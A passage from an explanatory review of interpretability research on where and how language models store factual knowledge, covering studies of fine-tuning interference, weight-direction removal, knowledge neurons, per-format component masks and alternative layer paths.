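This result comes from a one-layer transformer trained on artificial facts, where each subject is a single token. In a real model, "Michael Jordan" is two tokens with no single entry in the table, so some layers have to build his vector from both. The study acknowledges that the structure may then appear only in intermediate layers. The weights that build the vector would have to encode his sport, and they could be the same early MLP weights that Nanda and colleagues could not decode.

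### What happens when a model learns more facts

If facts share weights, learning new facts should damage old ones whose keys are similar. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found this pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They taught the model the countries of invented places and then tested its knowledge of real facts left out of that training.

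Some of the invented names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The researchers also made two intermediate types by replacing one or two tokens of a blended name. The table shows how similar each type was to real cities in the model's last layer before training, and how much accuracy the model later lost on old facts. A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Each test used 10,000 new facts.

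| Type of invented name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Blend with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Blend with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Blend of real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

With a million new facts, the loss reached 39 points for blended names but stayed between 0 and 4 for random identifiers. If the model had just lacked the capacity to store more facts, the identifiers should have caused a similar loss.

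Kaplan and colleagues explain the result with the same sum of outer products as in the four-neuron example. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan's answer towards Greece, by an amount that depends on the dot product of the two keys. The small loss with random identifiers doesn't mean that those facts used separate weights, since Ireland and France shared all four neurons in the example without interfering. However, a model that kept all its facts about cities in one region could show the same pattern. In their equation, $W$ describes the whole network's behaviour, so it doesn't identify a particular layer. The old facts may also still be in the weights but be harder to recall.

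A separate experiment with real facts that the model didn't know suggests that new facts are stored in the MLP layers. Training only those layers taught the model 94.1% of the facts, while training only attention taught it 1.0%. Accuracy on old facts ended at 78.2% after MLP training and 93.1% after attention training. New facts may not be stored where the old ones are, but the lower accuracy after MLP training suggests that they affect at least some of the same computations.

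### Removing directions from the weights

Researchers can also test for shared storage by removing patterns that run across all the weights in a matrix, instead of removing neurons. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, did this in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2. They rewrote each MLP matrix as a weighted sum of simple matrices:

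$$W = \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\, g_i a_j^{\top}$$

Here $a_j$ is a direction in the activations that enter the matrix, $g_i$ is a direction in the gradients at its output, and $c_{ij}$ is a number. Each $g_i a_j^{\top}$ is a direction in weight space that usually involves every row and column of the matrix.

The researchers ranked these directions by their average curvature over about 20 million tokens of text. Curvature measures how sharply the model's error rises when the weights move along a direction. A direction with a curvature of 100 on one text in 10,000 and zero on the rest would average 0.01, while a direction with a curvature of 1 on every text would average 1. Low average curvature can therefore mean that few texts depend on a direction, even if those few depend on it heavily.

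Merullo and colleagues kept the highest-curvature directions, which made up 60% of the total curvature, and removed the rest from two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained on several kinds of task.

| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
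| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The model could still answer questions when given the text, so the drop on factual questions was probably not just a loss of general ability. Facts seem to depend more on narrowly used directions than reasoning does, but much less than word-for-word memorisation does. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by at most a few points, while accuracy on company CEOs fell by 78% of its original level. The CEO relation is also the one on which linear decoding did so badly in GPT-J. But the order of the relations is only a rough guide to frequency, because the researchers took it from a measure of linear structure in an older model.

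These results fit a mixture in which common facts rely more on widely shared directions and rare facts rely more on specialised ones. They don't show that any one fact has its own direction, because the researchers removed many directions at once and chose the layers for their effect on memorised text rather than facts. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the removed directions may carry out precise calculations instead of storing memories, so some facts could be intact but harder to retrieve.

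### Does "distributed" depend on the units?

A fact that is spread over many neurons can still be compact in other units. In the four-neuron memory with two facts, a researcher could describe the layer by the directions $k_1$ and $k_2$ instead of by its neurons. Removing the direction $k_1$ gives

$$W - W k_1 k_1^{\top} = v_2 k_2^{\top}$$

The fact about Ireland is gone, and the fact about France is unchanged. The matrix stores Ireland's capital across four neurons but along only one direction, so the modular region hypothesis is true of this layer only if the units are directions rather than neurons.

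The best reply to evidence for distributed storage is that researchers who look only at neurons may miss regions that would be obvious in better units, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. Distributed alignment search learns a rotation of the activations that lines up with a variable in a proposed explanation of the model's behaviour. In Alpaca-7B, it found two true-or-false variables behind a simple task about prices. Each was compact in the rotated space but spread over many of the original coordinates. The task doesn't involve recalling facts, but the result shows that a compact cause can look distributed in the wrong units.

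Suitable units are almost too easy to find. Removing the direction of a particular input from any matrix, even a random one, removes the matrix's response to that input. Someone who already knows Ireland's key can therefore always find a direction for Ireland. Neurons are a less arbitrary choice of unit because the layer applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, which generally isn't true of a rotated set of directions.

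Sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to choose a direction for a particular fact, but a dictionary with too few active features can merge things that tend to occur together, such as "Ireland" and "Dublin", into one feature. In recent comparisons on interpretability, sparse-probing and causal-editing benchmarks, random baselines could score as well as trained autoencoders. A good score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the features an autoencoder finds.

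Showing that intervening on a direction changes the answer isn't enough either. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues found that an intervention on a learned subspace can work by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. To show that a model stores Ireland's capital compactly in some set of directions, a researcher would have to choose the set before looking at that fact, then check that removing one or two of the directions stops the model from answering "Dublin" however the question is worded, leaves "Paris" for France intact, and works better than removing one or two from a random set of the same size.

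## Is the same fact stored in more than one place?

If a few neurons store each fact, the same neurons should matter however the prompt is worded. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen and colleagues tested this in GPT-2, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, using a dataset with several wordings of each fact.

### Different neurons for different wordings

The researchers searched for the neurons behind each wording with three attribution methods, including the one that Dai and colleagues had used in BERT. They then gave each fact a consistency score:

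$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{\text{number of neurons selected for more than one wording}}{\text{number of neurons selected for any wording}}$$

Suppose one wording selects neurons a, b, c and d, another selects a, b, e and f, and a third selects a, g, h and i. Of these nine neurons, only a and b are selected by more than one wording, so the fact scores 2/9, or 0.22.

In LLaMA3-8B, 77% of facts scored below a fixed cut-off with all three methods, compared with 55% in LLaMA2-7B and 42% in GPT-2. These percentages depend on the cut-off chosen, so the average scores are more informative. In LLaMA3-8B, even the facts that passed averaged only 0.16 to 0.19, which means more than four-fifths of their neurons appeared for just one wording. The facts that failed averaged 0.03. Chen and colleagues also report a highly significant difference between the two groups, but they had sorted the facts by this score,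 so a difference was guaranteed.

A low score could mean that the model stores the fact separately for each wording. It could also mean that the fact is spread over many neurons that contribute almost equally, in which case a small change in wording could alter which ones pass the attribution method's cut-off. In one of the paper's examples, only "has the position of" changes to "holds the position of", and the method picks out different neurons.

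The researchers therefore erased the neurons they had found for one wording and tested the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, erasure of low-consistency facts in LLaMA3-8B scored 0.34 on the original wording and 0.04 on the others. For facts with higher consistency, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30. For the low-consistency facts, erasing the neurons for every wording at once raised the score on the other wordings from 0.04 to 0.40, but it also doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text, so some of the apparent erasure may have been general damage.

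A further experiment suggests that the wordings do share some neurons. Chen and colleagues selected neurons whose attribution scores were high on average and varied little between wordings. Erasing these neurons scored 0.30 on other wordings of the low-consistency facts and raised perplexity by only 9%. If each wording had an entirely separate store, such neurons would be hard to find. Searching one wording at a time seems to have missed them.

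### Does attention choose the neurons?

Chen and colleagues propose that neurons are tied to particular ways of asking for a fact, and that attention selects the right neurons for each prompt. They call this query localisation and offer it as a replacement for the idea that neurons are tied to the fact itself.

To test the role of attention, they found the token positions that received unusually high attention in each head and suppressed attention to them. This lowered the activations of the neurons linked to the current wording and made the right answer less likely. The activations of neurons linked to other wordings, and of randomly chosen neurons, changed little.

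This is good evidence that the neurons depend on attention, but neurons that respond to the whole question would have to depend on it anyway. Suppressing a head that copies the country's name to the end of the prompt could produce the same result, even if that head does not choose between several stores of "Dublin". A more direct test would run one wording of the question with the attention weights from another wording of equal length, and check whether the active neurons switched.

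The researchers also found that strengthening attention changed the answer less than suppressing it, which they take as further proof that attention selects knowledge without storing it. The argument is weak because a probability that is already high has little room to rise. The conclusion also conflicts with the finding by Geva and colleagues that some attention heads store links between subjects and answers in their weights.

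### Neurons that can replace each other

Even if two wordings of a fact use different neurons, one set may not be able to take over from the other. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that can, searching for pairs in which suppressing either neuron alone had little effect on the answer but suppressing both had a large one. They found such pairs in multilingual versions of BERT and GPT and in ordinary BERT and GPT-2, so the pairs were not just separate copies for different languages.

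The researchers call these degenerate knowledge neurons, after the biological term for different structures that can do the same job. They distinguish degeneracy from redundancy because each neuron may also help with other facts. Deleting one might leave the answer "Dublin" unchanged but damage the model's answer about another country.

A pair of neurons can pass this test without holding two copies of a fact, because a model converts scores into probabilities nonlinearly. Suppose "Dublin" is 5 points ahead of its only rival, and two neurons supply 2 of those points each. The probability of "Dublin" is then 99%. Removing one neuron leaves a lead of 3 points and a probability of 95%, a drop of 4 percentage points. Removing both leaves a lead of 1 point and a probability of 73%, a drop of 26 percentage points, even though the neurons' contributions to the score just add up. The two neurons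 could therefore be parts of one distributed store.

The limit to pairs is also arbitrary, and Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) extended the search to sets of any size in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*. They treated strongly connected neurons as close together and gradually increased the distance within which neurons counted as a group. They kept groups that stayed the same over a wide range of distances and gave the right answer a high probability when active.

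In GPT-2, suppressing some of a fact's sets reduced the answer's probability by 9.32% on average, while suppressing all of them reduced it by 55.60%. For facts with four sets, the reductions were 12% and 92%. Chen and colleagues report that most of the loss came when they suppressed the last remaining set. This pattern is better evidence of backups than the results for pairs, because additive contributions would usually produce a more gradual decline.

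Some of this contrast arises because the researchers kept only sets that already gave the answer a high probability. The answer also retained about 44% of its original probability after they suppressed every set, so other components must have contributed. The same comparison casts doubt on the earlier method, because suppressing both members of the pairs it found reduced the answer's probability by only 0.9%.

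### One fact in several question formats

Elhelo and colleagues changed the task, not just the wording of the prompt, and asked for the same fact in six formats. The model had to continue a sentence, fill in a blank, answer an open question, choose the right answer from four options, choose the wrong answer from two, or judge whether a statement was true.

They first looked at when facts appeared during training. They used OLMo-3-7B, whose developers have published versions saved throughout its training, and tested 230 facts at 105 points. If all formats drew on a single store, a fact the model knew in one format should be available in any other format the model could handle. In symbols, the prediction is

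$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\bar{t}),\; E(t)\big)$$

Here $E(f,t)$ is the training step at which the model can first recall fact $f$ in format $t$, $E(f,\bar{t})$ is the earliest step at which it can recall the fact in any other format, and $E(t)$ is the step at which it can first handle format $t$ in general. Suppose the model can complete "The capital of Ireland is" at step 80,000 and learns to handle multiple-choice questions at step 99,000. It should then choose "Dublin" from a list by step 99,000.

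The prediction failed for 47.9% of 1,031 combinations of fact and format, and for 50.3% in a model with 32 billion parameters. But the test is strict, because it compares each format with the earliest of the other five and counts a delay of one checkpoint as a failure. Checkpoints were about 14,000 steps apart for most of training. The model also had to give the right answer an average probability above 0.6, after an adjustment for guessing, so scores of 0.61 in one format and 0.59 in another could also count as a failure.

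Some formats also require less knowledge than others. If a single store gives "Dublin" a logit 3 higher than that of every other city, "Dublin" gets a probability of 87% when there are four options, but only 9% when there are 200 possible cities. The model would therefore pass a multiple-choice test long before it could name the capital without being given options.

The results partly fit this explanation. In most other formats, only 3% to 42% of the facts that the model knew in a format with options appeared on time, compared with 40% to 90% of the facts it could already produce without options. A single store that gradually grew stronger could explain much of this difference, but it explains less well why facts the model could already produce were often late in other formats.

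Elhelo and colleagues also tested whether the log-probability of the right answer was the sum of one number for the fact and one for the format. It wasn't, and the interaction between fact and format explained 23% of the variance in the final model. But a single store could also produce such an interaction. Suppose one fact has a strength of 1 point and another has 5, and an easier format adds 5 points to both. With two possible answers, the facts' log-probabilities differ by 0.31 in the harder format but only 0.002 in the easier one, because both probabilities are then close to 1.

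### A mask for each fact and format

The experiments on the model's components give stronger evidence. For each combination of fact and format, Elhelo and colleagues trained a mask, which is a set of on/off switches for every attention head and MLP neuron. Training searched for a small set of components that minimised

$$L = (p_{\text{removed}} - \tau)^2 + (p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{normal}})^2 + L_{\text{others}} + 10\,L_{\text{size}}$$

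All the probabilities are for the right answer. The first term makes the set necessary by pushing the probability after the set is removed down to $\tau$, the level of guessing. This level is 0 for an open question and 0.25 for a question with four options.

The next term makes the set sufficient. The researchers replaced "Ireland" with meaningless letters, then restored the chosen components' activations to what they are when the name is present. This should bring the probability back to normal. $L_{\text{others}}$ penalises changes to other facts in the same format and to the same fact in other formats, and $L_{\text{size}}$ penalises large sets.

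They trained the masks on five wordings per format and tested them on two others. They also prevented masks for the same fact from sharing components. In their main example, which covers 22 facts about countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing a set of components reduced accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Restoring a set recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost when the country's name was missing.

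Results in three other models were similar. The sets also remained largely separate when the researchers allowed them to overlap. On average, the neurons shared by two sets made up about 5% of all the neurons in either, compared with the 0.4% expected for random sets from the same layers. But there were exceptions. In Gemma-2-27B, restoring the components for filling in a blank also recovered 45% of the lost accuracy on open questions about official languages.

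### Separate sets are not spare copies

Removing the set for open questions made the model fail those questions, even though the set for multiple choice was intact. If the two sets were interchangeable copies, removing one would have done little harm. The table shows the expected result of removing one set, A, under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Open question after removing A | Multiple choice after removing A |
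|---|---|---|
| A is the only store | Fails | Fails |
| A serves open questions and B serves multiple choice | Fails | Still works |
| A and B are interchangeable copies | Still works | Still works |

The masks fit the middle row. Elhelo and colleagues make the same distinction and note that their method doesn't count the copies within a format. They suggest repeating the search after excluding the components already found, to see whether another necessary and sufficient set exists.

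The separation is weaker when the model can write out its reasoning. When Gemma-2-9B was asked which country a landmark is in, removing the set of components for the format in use reduced accuracy by 20% to 72% if the model answered directly and by 12% to 30% if it reasoned first. Removing the most important set from another format reduced accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11% to 31% with reasoning. Writing out the reasoning seems to let the model use components that it doesn't normally use for that format.

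### Has the search found a store?

A set that affects only open questions might handle that format instead of storing the fact. Elhelo and colleagues reply that a component for open questions in general should affect every fact in that format, while a shared store should affect the same fact in every format. Their sets did neither. They argue that a component specific to both a fact and a format must already contain information about which fact it is for, so it doesn't matter whether we call it a store or part of retrieval.

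That argument would work for a single component, but a set of components can be specific to one question format even if none of its members is. Suppose neuron A adds 2 points to the score of "Dublin" in both formats, and neuron B adds 2 points in open questions but subtracts 2 in multiple choice. Removing both lowers the score of "Dublin" by 4 points in open questions and leaves it unchanged in multiple choice. The pair then looks like a store used only for open questions, even though each neuron affects both formats.

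The mask is trained to find combinations like this among hundreds of thousands of neurons. A combination that also works on new wordings is stable, but its neurons may still serve other formats. Researchers could check this by randomly splitting the wordings of open questions into two groups and treating the groups as different formats. If the search found equally separate sets of neurons for these groups, finding separate sets for real formats would be weak evidence of separate storage.

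A mask trained on five wordings also worked on two new ones, so different wordings within a format must depend on some of the same components. The low consistency scores in the query localisation results of *Knowledge Localization* may therefore exaggerate how separate the wordings are.

### The shortest path through the layers

Hochman and colleagues looked for whole layers that can substitute for each other. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts per model to see which layers have to process the subject's name for the model to answer correctly.

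They first found where this processing can stop. They copied the vectors at "Ireland" from one layer into all the later ones, so that the name received no further processing, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered "Dublin". Counting from 0, this was layer 4.61 on average in LLaMA, which has 32 layers, and layer 7.97 in Qwen, which has 36.

They then tried to skip layers before that point. A skipped layer received the vectors for another subject of the same kind, such as France, so it could pass on information only about France. Starting with Ireland's initial vectors, they looked for the latest layer that could take these vectors as input and still lead to the right answer. If the model output "Dublin" when they fed the vectors into layer 4 but "Paris" when they fed them into layer 5, they added layer 4 to the path. They then repeated the search with layer 4's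 output.

| Average over 2,000 prompts | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the main path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Steps in the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |

The step counts include the initial vectors, so the main paths use about 4.9 layers in LLaMA and 7 in Qwen. This is good evidence that one layer is usually not enough. But two-thirds of the LLaMA paths use every layer up to the end of the path, so the title's description of retrieval as "non-contiguous" fits Qwen much better than LLaMA. The search is also greedy, taking the longest available jump each time without checking every combination, so it can miss shorter paths.

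The layers on a path needn't all store the fact. One may join the pieces of a name, another may add stored information about the person, and a third may put the result into a form that later components can read. Some layers also have to send information to later words. At least one layer on the path had this role for 50.1% of the LLaMA prompts and 63.8% of the Qwen prompts. In about 15% of paths, this transfer was needed as early as layer 0, before Hochman and colleagues expected the model to have computed the answer.

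### Are the alternative paths second copies?

To find alternative paths, the researchers repeated the search but let it continue to the last layer. These paths skipped more layers and ended much later, on average at layer 13.93 in LLaMA and 18.06 in Qwen. An alternative path only had to differ from the main one, so the two could share layers. For example, if one path used layers 4 and 8 and the other used 4, 11 and 14, both might get the fact from layer 4.

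Two paths that share no layers would be better evidence of two stores. If the layers on the main path had processed only France's vectors, they couldn't have supplied "Dublin" for Ireland. Even then, both paths might prepare Ireland's vectors for the same later store, such as an attention head whose weights link Ireland to Dublin.

For about a third of the prompts, the researchers could build a working path by joining the start of the main path to the end of the alternative. Many layers therefore seem able to do similar preparatory work, and they could do it without each storing a copy of the fact.

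To check for separate copies of a fact, a researcher could choose two paths with no shared layers and change the weights on one until it gave "Cork" as the capital of Ireland. If the other path still gave "Dublin", the model would have at least two sets of weights that could supply an answer. If both gave "Cork", they would probably depend on the same stored copy.

The location of the alternative paths also depends on the experiment. In another version, the skipped layers received an earlier vector for Ireland instead of one for France. The main paths barely changed, but the alternatives ended nearly four layers later in LLaMA and nearly three later in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not use these deeper layers in a normal run and that they could be leftovers from training. The results show what the model can do when researchers force it to use another path, but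 only suggest that it keeps several copies of a fact for normal use.

### Self-repair after ablation

Other experiments have found backups that become active without a search for a new path. Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023 that when they removed components a language model was using, other components compensated, which they called the hydra effect. Hochman and colleagues compare the hydra effect with backup attention heads that take over only when the main heads fail in the task of identifying an indirect object.

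Self-repair makes ablation results harder to interpret. Suppose one head adds 3 points to the score for "Dublin" and a later head adds 1. If removing the first head causes the later one to add 3 points instead of 1, the total falls only from 4 to 3. The first head then seems to contribute only 1 point, although it normally contributes 3 of the 4.

A model can compensate without having a second copy of the fact. A later layer might normally subtract 2 points from any answer that is far ahead, and stop doing so when the lead shrinks. The model would then recover some of its confidence in "Dublin" even though that layer held nothing about Ireland. Researchers could distinguish this from a real backup by checking whether the compensating component favours "Dublin" over other capitals or responds the same way to any leading answer.

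### Entity cells and several routes

Yona and colleagues disrupted a model's recall of one person or place by suppressing a single neuron, called an entity cell. This could happen even if the model stores a fact in several places, because every store might depend on the same early signal. For example, an Ireland neuron could activate one set of components for open questions, another for multiple choice and a third that serves as a backup. Suppressing the neuron would then disable all three, while removing any one set would leave the others working.

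The alternative paths suggest that some models may also have more than one way to access a fact. Many of these paths skip early layers, where Yona and colleagues found the top-ranked neurons in Qwen models. Changing those neurons had weaker effects in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen2.5-7B, and Hochman and colleagues found alternative paths for most prompts in Qwen3-8B. The two results are consistent, but the studies used different facts and interventions.

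Hochman and colleagues also tried to recover the subject's full name by inserting the vectors along each path into a prompt and having the model describe them. This worked for only 12.9% of the main paths in LLaMA and 9.1% in Qwen. The model may therefore retrieve a fact without first forming an easily readable representation of the subject's identity, although the test could also have missed one.

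To test how much depends on the early signal, a researcher could suppress Ireland's entity cell in Qwen3-8B, then send Ireland's initial vectors along an alternative path that skips the cell's layer. If the model answered "Dublin" again, the cell would be the usual route to the fact but not the only one. If it didn't, the path might need information that only the early layers can add, or the researcher might have chosen the wrong path.
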